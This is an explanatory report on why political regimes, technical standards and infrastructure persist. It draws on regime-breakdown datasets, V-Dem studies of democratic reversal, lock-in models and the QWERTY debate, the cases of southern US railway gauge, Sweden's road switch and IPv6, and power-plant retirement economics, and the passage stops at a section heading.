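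*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) reports that about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies after the Second World War also ended the regime. More than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of the leadership changes led to democracy. The end of an autocracy seldom restores what came before it, since the new rulers usually set up their own autocracy.

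### Deciding when a regime has ended

Geddes and colleagues identify 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime by its leadership group, the few people who actually make the most important decisions. A regime lasts as long as the rules about who can belong to that group stay the same. It ends if an opponent wins an election and takes office, if a different group takes over by force, or if the rulers themselves change the basic rules. A coup doesn't always end a regime. The regime continues if one general replaces another from the same circle, but it ends if the new general brings in officers from a different ethnic group in a country where politics is divided by ethnicity.

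The Historical Regimes Data go back to 1789 and cover more than 1,900 regimes. In *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) use a definition similar to that of Geddes and colleagues, but with a lower threshold for change. They count short transitional governments as regimes, and they record a new regime when a democracy gives women the vote. For the countries and years that both datasets cover, Geddes and colleagues find 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic periods, while the Historical Regimes Data contain 925 regimes. Dividing the same history into nearly twice as many regimes makes the average one appear about half as long.

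Iran between December 1925 and April 1979 shows how much this matters.

| What is counted | Result for Iran | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers | Two shahs, father and son | About 16 and 37 years |
| Regimes, by Geddes and colleagues | One monarchy | 53 years |
| Regimes, by Djuve and colleagues | Three regimes and a transitional period | About 16, 12 and 25 years, then 11 weeks |
| Unbroken autocracy | One spell | Did not end in 1979 |

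In Iran, Djuve and colleagues end one regime with the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and another with the 1953 coup that removed Prime Minister Mohammad Mosaddeq. They argue that an elected prime minister held real power before the coup and the Shah ruled personally after it, so treating the whole period as one regime would hide a large change. Geddes and colleagues count the period as one regime because the monarchy survived.

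Using proxies for regime change causes large errors in estimates of how long autocracies last. Geddes and colleagues calculate that treating changes of leader as regime changes understates the stability of autocracies by about 50%, while counting only transitions to democracy overstates their survival by 100%.

V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, scores each country's electoral democracy every year on a scale from 0 to 1 and looks for episodes in which the score changes substantially. An episode starts with a change of at least 0.01 in a year and counts if the total change reaches 0.10. It ends when the score stays nearly still for five years or clearly reverses. Our World in Data (2026), which republishes the data, reports that only about 32% of episodes produce a transition from one type of regime to another. Episodes record declines and recoveries in democracy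 that a list of regime endings would miss, though they don't measure how long a regime lasts.

### Which autocracies last longest

Monarchies are the most durable autocracies in Geddes and colleagues' data, with about a 2% chance of ending each year. Military regimes are the least durable, at about 13%. If those rates were constant, half of monarchies would end within about 35 years and half of military regimes within about 5. Geddes's earlier research found that regimes run by a dominant party lasted much longer than military ones, with personalist regimes, in which one man controls policy and appointments, in between.

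The 2% risk for monarchies partly reflects the fact that the more durable ones survived. Many monarchies fell in the first decades after the Second World War, and the number has been stable since then, so a new monarchy wouldn't necessarily face the same risk.

Regimes also differ in how much their survival depends on one leader. In monarchies, rulers lose power about twice as often as the regime ends, and the gap is wider in dominant-party regimes. In personalist regimes the two rates are similar, because the regime usually ends when its leader loses power. Across all types, the average dictator lost power after about seven years and the average regime lasted about twice as long.

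Personalist rulers also have more to fear from losing power. After leaving office, 69% of them faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37% of leaders in dominant-party regimes. Former dictators are safer when democracy follows than when another autocracy does, but even then only 36% of personalist leaders avoided all three fates, compared with 80% of party leaders and 63% of military leaders. Geddes and colleagues suggest that this is why personalist dictators seldom negotiate an exit. Foreign governments trying to end such a regime might need to offer its leader a safe place to live as well as cut off aid.

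How a regime began also seems to affect how long it lasts. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, in *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), find that autocracies founded through violent social revolution, such as those in the Soviet Union, China and Cuba, last far longer than others. In their account, revolutionaries pursue radical policies that provoke civil war or foreign attack. The fighting unites the new elite and gives it a loyal army and police. It also destroys the churches, landowners and old armies that could have organised an opposition.

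This may be partly sorting again, because early wars also remove weak revolutionary governments, such as the Khmer Rouge, which ruled Cambodia for less than four years before Vietnam drove it out. But destroying rival groups makes reversal harder either way. If a revolution has wiped out the old elite, opponents may be able to overthrow the regime but have no old elite to return to power.

### What ends regimes

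The Historical Regimes Data record how each regime ended. Coups are the most common cause when military coups are combined with those by palace insiders or party members. When the types of coup are counted separately, the largest category, slightly ahead of military coups, is change that the rulers guided themselves, other than liberalisation. Examples are planned moves from monarchy to republic, mergers of kingdoms and colonial powers' transfers of self-rule. Many regimes ended without anyone defeating them, so a high rate of endings doesn't always mean that opponents had a good chance of success.

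Regime breakdowns cluster in time even more than repeals of major laws do. According to Djuve and colleagues, about 20% of the world's regimes broke down in 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe, and nearly as many did in the years just after each world war. Between 1880 and the First World War, 1% to 5% broke down each year. The rate has also been fairly low since 1995.

The main causes have peaked at different times:

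- Coups were most frequent in the 1960s and 1970s, with earlier high points in the 1840s and 1850s and in the 1930s.
- Uprisings peaked around 1848 and in the 1920s, and by the 2010s they were almost as common again.
- Defeat in war ended the most regimes during the Napoleonic period and around the end of the Second World War.
- Liberalisation guided by the rulers peaked around the end of the Cold War, after smaller peaks in the 1820s and 1860s.

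Coups have become rare before and then returned. A study that began in 1960 would show only a steady decline, which might suggest that coups were disappearing.

Regimes were more likely to break down in poor countries, after weak economic growth, and at middling levels of democracy. Low income was linked most strongly to uprisings, while middling democracy was linked to coups and to changes guided by the rulers. One common explanation is that half-democratic governments are too open to crush their opponents but still don't give them a fair chance of winning. These are correlations, and they were clearest between the First World War and the first years after the Cold War, so they may not hold as well today.

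Elections can end an autocratic regime as well as replace a government. Zambia's ruling party seemed secure until it lost the 2021 election. Elections matter most where a ruler has weakened democracy without abolishing the vote, as has usually happened in recent democratic declines.

### When a ruler dies

A ruler's natural death is the least common cause of regime breakdown in the Historical Regimes Data. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found that when dictators died in office after the Second World War, their regimes survived about nine times out of ten. A death leaves a vacancy without creating an organised opposition. The ruler's allies also have a strong shared interest in agreeing on a successor, because they could lose their positions or their lives if the regime fell.

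This doesn't prove that leaders are unimportant to their regimes. Dictators who die in office are the ones nobody managed to remove first, so their regimes were probably stronger than average. The death of a ruler who was already struggling might have a larger effect.

The researcher Anders Sandberg estimates that abolishing ageing would add about four years to the average dictator's rule. The effect is small because most dictators lose power before they would die of old age. For example, a dictator with a 2% chance each year of dying and a 6% chance of losing power for other reasons would rule for 12.5 years on average. Without the risk of death, he would rule for about 16.7 years.

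Longer lives would affect the longest reigns more than the average reign. With the same made-up numbers, the share of dictators still in power after fifty years would rise from 1.8% to 5%. A few very long reigns could matter more than a modest change in the average, especially in personalist regimes, which tend to fall with their leaders. Coups, uprisings and elections could still remove dictators who lived longer, although AI might weaken some of those too.

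### How often countries recover from a decline

V-Dem's researchers measure reversal by counting U-turns, in which a decline in democracy is closely followed by a recovery linked to it. Nord, who led this research, counts 102 U-turns among 198 declines between 1900 and 2023, or 52%. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the research, reported 98 U-turns, or 48% of the declines that had finished. That share excludes 40 declines still under way, because their outcomes were not yet known. Including them would have lowered it to 40%.

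To count as a U-turn, the recovery must begin within five years of the end of the decline. Nord and colleagues chose five years because it usually leaves time for at least one election, and they acknowledge that the cutoff is arbitrary. They also treat the short gap as a sign that the recovery was a reaction to the decline, without checking every case in detail.

The U-turn data include only one of Argentina's two returns to democracy, and leave out the one that lasted longer. Argentina's score fell from 0.52 to 0.10 after the coup of 1966, then rose to 0.57 by 1974 after elections brought back Juan Perón, which counts as a U-turn. The military seized power again in 1976. Democracy returned in 1983, but this doesn't count because the gap between the decline and the recovery was six years.

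The 52% also includes countries that were never democratic. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) examine the 68 turnarounds between 1900 and 2022 that ended near their starting score. They point out that 36 of these began and ended below the level they treat as democratic. An autocracy that becomes harsher and then somewhat milder can count as a U-turn without holding free elections.

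According to a V-Dem briefing of January 2025, 46% of the declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023 were reversed after democracy had broken down, on average within about five years of the start of the decline. Another 11% stopped before a breakdown, and the remaining 43% were neither stopped nor reversed. These percentages appear to leave out declines with no known outcome, because V-Dem lists 99 declines, but the nine that avoided a breakdown are 11% of only about 84.

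Estimates of how often declining democracies collapse also differ partly because some leave out unfinished cases. V-Dem finds that democracy broke down in 41 of the 49 declines since 1994 with a known outcome, or 84%. In *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*, Robert Kaufman (2025; not the Kaufman who studied agencies) lists 24 democracies that suffered serious declines and finds that only 12 became autocracies. He includes declines that were still going on in 2024 and counts those countries as survivors if they had not yet become autocracies. Counting V-Dem's 15 undecided cases as survivors would lower its figure from 84% to 64%. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in how the two lists were compiled.

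V-Dem also reports that, with the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy has recovered from a breakdown after a decline lasting more than ten years. It concludes that autocratic rule becomes almost impossible to reverse after a decade. The pattern suggests that early resistance is more promising, but it could also appear if countries with strong courts and opposition parties tend to recover early, leaving mostly countries without them among the longer declines.

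The phrase "almost impossible to reverse" is also stronger than the data support. Nord and colleagues describe Augusto Pinochet's government in Chile and Ferdinand Marcos's in the Philippines as durable autocracies, but both countries later returned to democracy. V-Dem would treat those returns as separate episodes because they came too long after the decline. The 43% therefore includes countries that recovered too late to count as U-turns, as well as lasting autocracies.

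### Why so few recoveries hold

Bianchi and colleagues report that when countries returned to democracy before 1994, about 82% kept the level they had regained for at least five years, but since 1994 nearly 90% have failed to do so. *Can America recover from Trump?* (2025), an article comparing this study with V-Dem's, describes their conclusions as seemingly opposite. The conclusions are compatible because the two studies measure different stages.

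| | V-Dem | Bianchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Declines since 1900 that began in democracies | Returns to democracy since 1994 |
| Test | Did a linked recovery follow the breakdown? | Did the score then avoid falling by more than 0.05 for five years? |
| Passed | 46% | About 10% |

Suppose a democracy's score falls from 0.65 to 0.40, recovers to 0.62, and slips to 0.56 three years later. V-Dem would record a successful U-turn. Bianchi and colleagues would record a failed recovery, because the later drop of 0.06 is more than they allow. Yet the country would still be above 0.50, their threshold for a democracy, and the drop would be too small for V-Dem to count as a new decline.

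According to V-Dem, 54% of democratic breakdowns since 1994 were reversed. If about 11% of those recoveries held steady for five years, only about 6% of breakdowns led to a stable recovery. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from studies that don't use exactly the same cases, but it is far below the 54% that a count of U-turns would suggest.

The 90% figure includes some recoveries that were too recent to judge. Bianchi and colleagues name 21 recoveries since 1994, of which only those in Mali and Malawi lasted five years, but five of the others ended in 2022, the last year of the data. Leaving those five out gives 14 failures in 16 cases, or about 88%, so the conclusion barely changes. The lack of a comparison group is a more serious problem. Scores have fallen in many countries over the past decade, and Bianchi and colleagues don't report how many democracies with no recent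 breakdown also lost more than 0.05 in five years, so it is hard to tell how much of the fragility comes from the earlier breakdown and how much from a bad period for democracy everywhere.

But the two successes, Mali and Malawi, both fell below the democratic threshold in the sixth year, and Mali then had coups in 2020 and 2021.

The change since 1994 is probably related to how democracies now decline. Many early U-turns were in European countries that Germany occupied during the Second World War, such as the Netherlands, where the old system could return once Germany was defeated. AlterNet's *Still 'at risk'* reports that Nord and Cheeseman, who worked on the opposing studies, agree that coups and revolutions used to topple most democracies but that this has changed. Today an elected leader is more likely to weaken democracy gradually, through new laws and appointments. Those laws and appointees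 can remain in place after the leader loses an election.

In Poland, for example, judges appointed under the Law and Justice party kept their seats after voters removed its government. The party won power in 2015, took control of public broadcasting and filled the Constitutional Tribunal with loyalists. After the party lost its majority in 2023, the tribunal obstructed the new government's attempts to reform the media, and President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the party, vetoed bills to reform the tribunal. In June 2025, another candidate backed by the party won the presidency.

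Such appointees are veto players. If a new government follows the proper procedures, these allies of the old rulers can delay reform for years. Ignoring the procedures would be faster, but it would weaken the legal protections the government is trying to restore, and its successors could ignore the procedures too.

New governments may not want a full reversal either, because an opposition can object to who holds excessive powers without objecting to the powers themselves. In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 on a promise to limit its powers. Three years later he dismissed the prime minister and tried to replace him with Mahinda Rajapaksa, the former president he had campaigned against. The attempt failed, but Rajapaksa's brother won the next presidential election.

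*Democratic Resilience in the United States* finds that when elected leaders weaken democracy from within, few, if any, of the countries that recover regain their earlier quality of democracy. Nord and colleagues found that 93% of U-turns, in which a decline is followed by a recovery, restored or improved on the earlier level. Their figure is higher partly because they count a country as restored if it ends within 0.10 of its starting score, which leaves room for noticeable damage. It also covers wartime occupations, short-lived coups and recoveries within autocracies.

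Counts of democracies leave out much of the movement into and out of democracy. Robert Kaufman cites Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, whose count of free countries fell only from 90 to 84 between 2013 and 2023. A net change this small can occur even when many countries change status, because gains and losses offset each other.

*Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's latest annual report (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), finds that 18 countries were becoming more democratic at the end of 2025, 10 of them through U-turns that reversed an earlier decline. Another 44 were becoming less democratic, and in 20 of those the decline had undone an earlier move toward democracy.

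Some of the recoveries V-Dem had recently praised were also in doubt. Its January 2025 briefing listed the United States among the democracies that had avoided a breakdown, and Zambia among those that had recovered from one. According to the 2026 report, democracy in the United States fell to its 1965 level during 2025. The report now cites Zambia as an example of how fragile a U-turn can be.

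## Why technical standards persist and how some were changed

The American firm Remington began selling typewriters with the QWERTY keyboard layout in the 1870s. QWERTY has outlasted most of the regimes and constitutions of that time without anyone having to defend it, although people are free to build or buy a different keyboard. Standards like this persist largely because people want to use what others use. Economists use the term "technological lock-in" for cases where users stay with a technology because switching alone would leave them worse off.

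### How a small lead becomes permanent

The economist Brian Arthur modelled this process in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), an early version of his better-known *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, people choose one at a time between two technologies and keep what they choose. Both technologies have increasing returns, meaning that each becomes more valuable to the next person as more people adopt it.

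Suppose half of the people value technology A at 10 and B at 8, while the other half value B at 10 and A at 8. They arrive in random order, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. At first everybody picks their favourite, so A's lead rises or falls by one at random with each arrival. A lead of 20 adopters is worth 20 × 0.1 = 2, which cancels the other group's preference for B. Once A leads by more than 20, both groups choose A, and every new choice widens the gap.

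On average, one technology gets 21 adopters ahead of the other after 441 adoptions in total. It then has only about 52% of the market, but every later adopter will choose it.

The better technology can lose. Suppose A's supporters value it at 12 instead of 10, so people would be better off in total if everyone used A rather than B. A's supporters now keep choosing A until B leads by more than 40. This improves A's chances, but B still wins about one time in three.

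Increasing returns are essential to this result. Arthur's counterexample is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as it spreads because builders use up the best dam sites. When returns diminish like this, the leading technology becomes less attractive, and early accidents stop mattering. Returns also have to keep increasing until the bonus from earlier adopters outweighs a new adopter's own preference. If that preference is worth 2 and the bonus can never exceed 1.5, A and B will share the market indefinitely.

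The subsidy B would need is a rough measure of how entrenched A is. When A leads by 21, a subsidy of just over 0.1 per person wins back B's natural supporters. When A leads by 200, the subsidy must exceed 18, which is more than B is worth to them without any other users. Arthur warns that governments can't easily use subsidies to keep two such technologies in balance, because a small subsidy has no effect and a large one can drive out the leader.

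### What a better newcomer must offer

In Arthur's model, adopters benefit only from those who chose before them. Users of a shared standard also benefit from people who adopt it later, and they can switch, so the calculation is slightly different.

Suppose 1,000 people use standard A, which is worth 10 to each of them plus 0.1 for every user of A. A new standard, C, is worth 20 to each user plus 0.1 for every user of C, and switching costs each person 4.

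| What happens | Value to each person who makes this choice |
|---|---|
| Everyone stays with A | 110 |
| One person switches to C alone | About 16 |
| Everyone switches to C | 116 |

C is worth twice as much as A by itself, and each user would gain 6 if everyone switched together, but a user who switched alone would lose about 94. To attract its first user without coordination, C would have to be worth about 114 by itself, more than eleven times as much as A.

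A joint switch can succeed without everyone's agreement, because once about 470 of the 1,000 have moved, the others gain by following. People who are confident that 470 others will move therefore have a reason to move too, so expectations can have the same effect as a very large subsidy. Expectations can also keep an old standard in place, since a better one will fail if everyone expects it to.

### The dispute over QWERTY

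*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), by the economic historian Paul David, made the keyboard the standard example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes, who invented the typewriter that Remington sold, had rearranged its keys so that the metal typebars would jam less often. By the 1880s, rival machines avoided jams in other ways. Some had a main row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. The United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of that decade, yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

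David attributes QWERTY's persistence to touch typing, which typists developed on Remington's keyboard in the late 1880s. A typewriter was useful only to someone who knew its layout. As more typists learned QWERTY, employers had more reason to buy QWERTY machines, which in turn gave learners more reason to choose QWERTY. Typists could not easily relearn, but manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew.

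David also claimed that the industry had settled on the wrong layout. He cited 1940s US Navy experiments with a keyboard designed by August Dvorak, in which faster typing supposedly repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). Their 1996 article in *Reason*, *Typing Errors*, describes the Navy report, in which 14 typists retrained on Dvorak for 83 hours and improved from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 had extra training on QWERTY and improved by 28% from 29 words a minute. But the report used single tests at the start and end for the Dvorak group, and the average of four tests each time for the QWERTY group. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the starting tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. The report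 also doesn't explain how the Navy chose the typists, and Dvorak, who owned the patent, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

These flaws make the study unreliable, but they don't show that QWERTY was just as good. Doubling the QWERTY group's gain would bring it to about 16 words a minute, compared with 24 for the Dvorak group. Averaging the final tests hid some further improvement, but nobody can tell how much.

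A 1956 study for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government, found that QWERTY typists were about as fast as Dvorak typists, or faster. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, Dvorak's supporters accuse the study's author of bias too, saying that he had a grudge against Dvorak and had publicly opposed new keyboards before he began the study.

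In three ergonomic studies, the Dvorak keyboard was 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster than QWERTY. If retraining takes 80 hours and makes someone 5% faster, they make up the lost time after about 1,600 hours of typing. A full-time typist would do that in about a year, but someone who types for an hour a day would need more than four years. Many people could sensibly stay with QWERTY even if Dvorak is slightly better.

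Kay (2013) argues in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient solutions to the problems of their time. That would help explain why QWERTY became the standard, but not why it is still the standard on devices without typebars.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Path dependence means that a later outcome depends on earlier choices or accidents that could have gone otherwise. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis separate three versions of the idea:

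- In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when chance decides between two equally good standards.
- In second-degree path dependence, people come to regret the choice, but they could not have known better when they made it.
- In third-degree path dependence, people had a better option that they could have recognised and achieved, but they didn't take it.

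Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are common, but doubt that the third is. If a technology would create more value in the long run, its owner can pay people to adopt it early and recover the money later. They illustrate this with one of Arthur's examples, in which the first adopter gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B becomes better once enough people use it. With 100 adopters, they calculate that A's owner could profitably spend up to 1,450 on attracting users and B's owner up to 2,090, enough to outbid A's owner.

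Sony's Betamax video recorder lost an early lead to the rival VHS format. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and almost monopolised the American market for two years. In 1977, the electronics company RCA began selling VHS recorders. VHS tapes were larger, so they could record for four hours, compared with two for Betamax, and VHS was outselling Betamax within months. But most households didn't own a recorder yet, so most buyers had nothing to switch from.

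The argument about owners is less convincing when nobody owns the whole system. David points out that nobody designed the combination of typists, typing schools, employers and manufacturers that kept QWERTY in place. Liebowitz and Margolis don't consider an old standard a mistake if the effort of organising a joint switch would outweigh the gain. This is a reasonable test of efficiency, but it makes third-degree path dependence hard to find almost by definition. A standard that passes the test can still be very hard to change, as in second-degree path dependence, where nobody is at fault.

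Computers have since removed most of the coordination problem, because users can change their keyboard layout in the settings without waiting for anyone else. Very few people do, which suggests that QWERTY now persists more because relearning takes effort than because people need to match each other. David's account of how QWERTY became standard holds up fairly well, but there is little good evidence that it was the wrong layout. In a later paper, David acknowledges that judging how much path dependence matters economically raises difficult questions about what would have happened otherwise.

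### Lock-in in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can make one technology better by design, which avoids the argument over Dvorak. In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) had small groups choose repeatedly between two platforms that became more rewarding as others joined. They made one platform better and gave the inferior one a head start, in some cases by making it the only choice for a period. None of 60 such markets got stuck on the inferior platform, according to their summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009).

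Hossain's university, HKUST (2010), presented this as evidence that the market always goes to the superior platform. Heggedal and Helland (2012) found that the result depends on the payoffs. They first repeated the experiment and got almost the same result. Then they raised some of the payoffs that people received when a group had not settled on one platform. The change did not affect which platform was best for everyone or which was the safer choice, but groups no longer almost always settled on the superior one.

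Small groups can also escape a bad standard by luck. Suppose a better platform wins once at least half of users try it in the same round, and each user has a 20% chance of trying it each round. In a group of four, at least two will try it in 18% of rounds, so the group will probably switch within a few rounds. In a market of 1,000 people, the chance that at least 500 try it in the same round is practically zero. Laboratory subjects also don't have to retrain or replace equipment.

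Coordination can be difficult even for two people. Ballard and Boosey's *Dynamic coordination with switching costs* models two players who look for compatible platforms and can't be sure whether they have found them. The players stay put while they are optimistic, but once they become pessimistic, each switches at random, so both may move at once and still fail to match.

The experiments are good evidence that people don't blindly follow whichever platform came first, but weak evidence about how millions of users would behave if they couldn't see each other's choices and had to pay to switch.

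### How the southern railways changed gauge

A railway's gauge is the distance between its rails. Railways with different gauges can't easily exchange trains, so each line has a strong reason to match its neighbours. *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890*, by the economic historian Douglas Puffert, traces how this worked.

Small events had large effects, as in Arthur's model. The promoters of an early Ohio railway reportedly bought a locomotive because they liked its whistle, then built their track to fit it. Most other railways in the state copied their gauge of 4 feet 10 inches. But matching its neighbours' gauge mattered more to a railway than matching the majority across the continent, so standards formed region by region. By the 1860s there were nine gauge regions, and a train from the average starting point could reach only 18% of the network without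 a change of gauge.

As long-distance traffic grew, these breaks in gauge became more expensive, and most regions converted to 4 feet 8.5 inches. The South kept its 5-foot gauge the longest. In 1881, railroads on its edge began converting so they could exchange traffic with the North. Each conversion created new breaks within the South and put more pressure on the remaining railroads to convert.

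The managers of all the major southern lines discussed the difference in gauge from northern lines in 1885 and planned a joint switch at a conference in February 1886. On 31 May and 1 June, workers converted over 13,000 miles of track, and another 1,500 miles within a few days. The companies altered their locomotives and wagons over several months before and after. They chose a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the northern standard for trains to run on both.

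The gauge change was cheap. Puffert reports an estimate of $150 per mile for track and equipment, or about $2.2 million for 14,500 miles. Most of the cost of a railway lay in preparing the ground, which did not need to change. Workers often only had to pull up the spikes, push one rail inward and spike it down again. Conversion could cost much more elsewhere. In 1871, the Ohio and Mississippi Railroad paid about $1,066 per mile for track, plus $5,060 per locomotive.

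Railway companies also found ways to share the cost, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect. When a Canadian line that linked two American railways added a third rail so that trains of both gauges could use it, the two railways paid much of the bill. The Pennsylvania Railroad took long leases on lines in Ohio and New Jersey, then changed their gauge itself.

The joint switch of gauge made trade easier, and freight on routes between North and South moved from steamships to the railways. Prices didn't fall, probably because the southern companies were colluding. Companies that already cooperated on prices may also have found it easier to agree on a gauge.

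Puffert thinks the case partly supports both sides of the dispute over path dependence. Accidents and poor foresight created the different gauges, and companies seeking profit later removed most of them. But the resulting standard is itself locked in. Many engineers today think a somewhat broader gauge would be slightly better, but nobody is converting the continent's railways again.

### How Sweden changed sides

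Arthur's simplest example of increasing returns is which side of the road people drive on. If drivers on an island can choose either side, they will soon all choose the same one, and no individual will want to change.

Sweden drove on the left until 1967, although its neighbours Norway and Finland drove on the right. Most Swedish cars already had their steering wheels on the left, which suits driving on the right. In a 1955 referendum, about 83% of voters rejected switching to the right, but parliament approved the switch in 1963. The government spent the next four years preparing signs, junctions and a large publicity campaign. It banned most private traffic on the night of the change, and drivers switched sides at 5 a.m. on 3 September.

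Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to driving on the right cost roughly 600 million kronor. Buses needed doors on the other side, and several cities gave up tram lines instead of rebuilding them. Accidents fell at first, probably because people drove more carefully, but returned to their earlier level within about two years.

Once the Swedish government had set a date for switching to driving on the right, the new rule needed little enforcement, because even drivers who had voted against the change wanted to be on the same side as everyone else. The 1955 vote therefore makes the old rule look more entrenched than it was.

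### Why IPv6 is taking decades

Every device on the internet needs an address. The older addressing standard, IPv4, allows about 4.3 billion of them, which is too few. Engineers published its replacement, IPv6, in the 1990s, and the central pool of unused IPv4 addresses ran out in 2011. The share of Google's users who reached it over IPv6 rose from less than 1% in mid-2012 to just under half in 2025. Many of those users' networks still run IPv4 as well, so IPv4 has been replaced less than that share suggests.

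A device that uses only IPv6 can't communicate directly with one that uses only IPv4. Network operators get around this by running both standards at once or translating between them. They also let many devices share one IPv4 address, which eases the shortage of IPv4 addresses. A company can therefore delay its switch to IPv6 and still reach almost everyone, but if it drops IPv4 without a translator, it loses contact with part of the internet.

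### What separated the successful switches

| | Southern railways | Sweden | IPv6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to move | The region's railway companies | Every road user | Tens of thousands of networks and their users |
| Coordinator | A conference of managers | The government | Nobody able to set a binding date |
| Converters | Available, but costly | None possible | Cheap and effective |
| Incompatible equipment | All track and trains, mostly cheap to alter | Signs, junctions, buses and trams | Network equipment and software |
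| Time taken | Under four months from the conference | About four years from the vote in parliament | About three decades so far |

The number of independent adopters matters less than whether someone can make them switch together. Far more drivers had to change sides of the road in Sweden than railway companies had to change gauge in the American South, but one government controlled Sweden's roads. No organisation has that power over the internet. Without a coordinator, a large number of adopters is a serious obstacle because each can wait for the others to switch first.

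The amount of incompatible equipment also matters less than the cost of altering it. The southern railways had thousands of miles of track in the wrong gauge, but they could move a rail in minutes. Puffert suggests that some other parts of the world still have several gauges because conversion would cost too much for the traffic it would attract, or because different governments own the railways.

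Converters can speed up a change or delay it. The Erie Railroad in New York laid a third rail along its main line, which let more than 20 connected companies convert when it suited them and use their old locomotives until they wore out. Railways with poor converters had more reason to change their track. Canada's Grand Trunk Railway tried wagons with adjustable wheels, found they worked badly, and converted its track. The converters for IPv4 work well enough that many networks have little reason to hurry the switch to IPv6.

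The railways and Sweden were also joining a larger network, an advantage that these features leave out. Most of North America already used a compatible gauge, and Sweden's neighbours already drove on the right. The benefits of matching others normally protect an old standard, but in these cases they favoured the new one. IPv6 began with almost no users, so it is a better guide to what happens when a new standard has to replace one that nearly everybody uses. Three cases are too few to show how much each difference contributed.

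Some owners of standards don't want converters. The Erie's promoters chose a 6-foot gauge partly to keep traffic from moving to other companies' lines. Farrell and Klemperer argue in *Coordination and Lock-In* that dominant firms often profit more from incompatible products than from compatible ones, and they favour public policies that encourage compatibility. Such policies would let users leave a dominant standard one at a time instead of waiting for a joint switch.

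## How infrastructure fixes later choices

The southern railways changed gauge cheaply because they only had to move the rails. Moving the routes would have meant preparing new ground and abandoning the stations, warehouses and towns along the old lines.

Infrastructure stays in use for three main reasons. Its construction cost is sunk (closing it will not recover the money), so an owner may keep running a plant that no one would build today. Other assets may depend on it, as factories depend on a power station. It also affects where people settle, and they may stay long after the original reason for living there has gone.

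### When an owner closes a plant

A company deciding whether to build a power plant has to expect to recover the cost of construction. Once the plant exists, the owner compares its revenue only with the costs that closing would avoid. In the simplest case, closing a fossil fuel plant pays when

$$pq < (f + ec)q + M$$

Here $q$ is the plant's yearly output, $p$ is the price of electricity, $f$ is the fuel cost per megawatt-hour, $e$ is the carbon dioxide emitted per megawatt-hour, $c$ is the carbon price, and $M$ is the yearly fixed cost of running the plant. None of these terms includes the construction cost.

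*Optimal Retirement of European Fossil Fuel Power Plants* (Rhoden, 2026) gives illustrative costs. On those figures, a 60-year-old coal plant produces about 911 megawatt-hours a year per megawatt of capacity, which sell for about €72,900 at €80 each. Subtracting €10,600 for fuel and €37,000 for fixed costs leaves about €25,300. Generating that electricity emits about 790 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a carbon price above €32 a tonne makes the plant unprofitable.

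A new plant of the same type would produce more and earn about €77,000 before carbon costs. If financing its construction cost €100,000 a year, nobody would build it even with a carbon price of zero. Yet the owner of the old plant would keep it open until the carbon price passed €32.

Owners have financial reasons to delay closing a power plant. Demolition costs about €180,000 per megawatt after selling the scrap, and postponing that bill saves interest, so closing becomes worthwhile only at a higher carbon price, about €42. Because closure is permanent, owners also have a reason to wait if the carbon price might fall again. When Rhoden lets the price vary by 50% in either direction around the same average, the threshold rises to about €47. The threshold for permanent closure would be much higher if the owner could shut the plant temporarily. An earlier study that Rhoden cites put it at €162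 for one European coal plant with that option and about €46 without it.

At a carbon price of €80, close to the recent European average, all 850 plants in Rhoden's model close within the first five years. Rhoden stresses that this is not a forecast. The model's largest omission is that electricity prices would rise as plants closed and power became scarcer. If the electricity price rose from €80 to €95, the simple break-even carbon price for the old coal plant would rise from €32 to about €49. The model also leaves out payments for keeping plants available and any requirement to maintain electricity supply.

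These omissions matter because customers' homes and equipment depend on the electricity, even if a plant loses money. Edianto, Trencher and colleagues (2023) try to account for this dependence in *Forecasting coal power plant retirement ages and lock-in with random forest regression*, using an index that combines the age, expected retirement age and capacity of a country's coal plants with coal's share of its electricity. Mongolia has only 12 coal units but scores highest because they were expected to supply 93% of its electricity in 2025. The index is a reasonable way to rank countries, but it doesn't give the cost of replacing the coal.

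Governments may also keep plants open for reasons other than profit, such as jobs or cheap electricity. allAfrica's *Governments Are Failing to Rein in Emissions From Their Own Power Plants* (2026) describes a study that compared the emissions of 13,661 plants in 2009 and 2018. Several kinds of policy, including carbon pricing, were associated with emissions cuts at investor-owned plants, but only renewable energy requirements were associated with significant cuts at government-owned plants. These are correlations, but they suggest that the retirement condition above does not describe many publicly owned plants well.

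### Committed emissions

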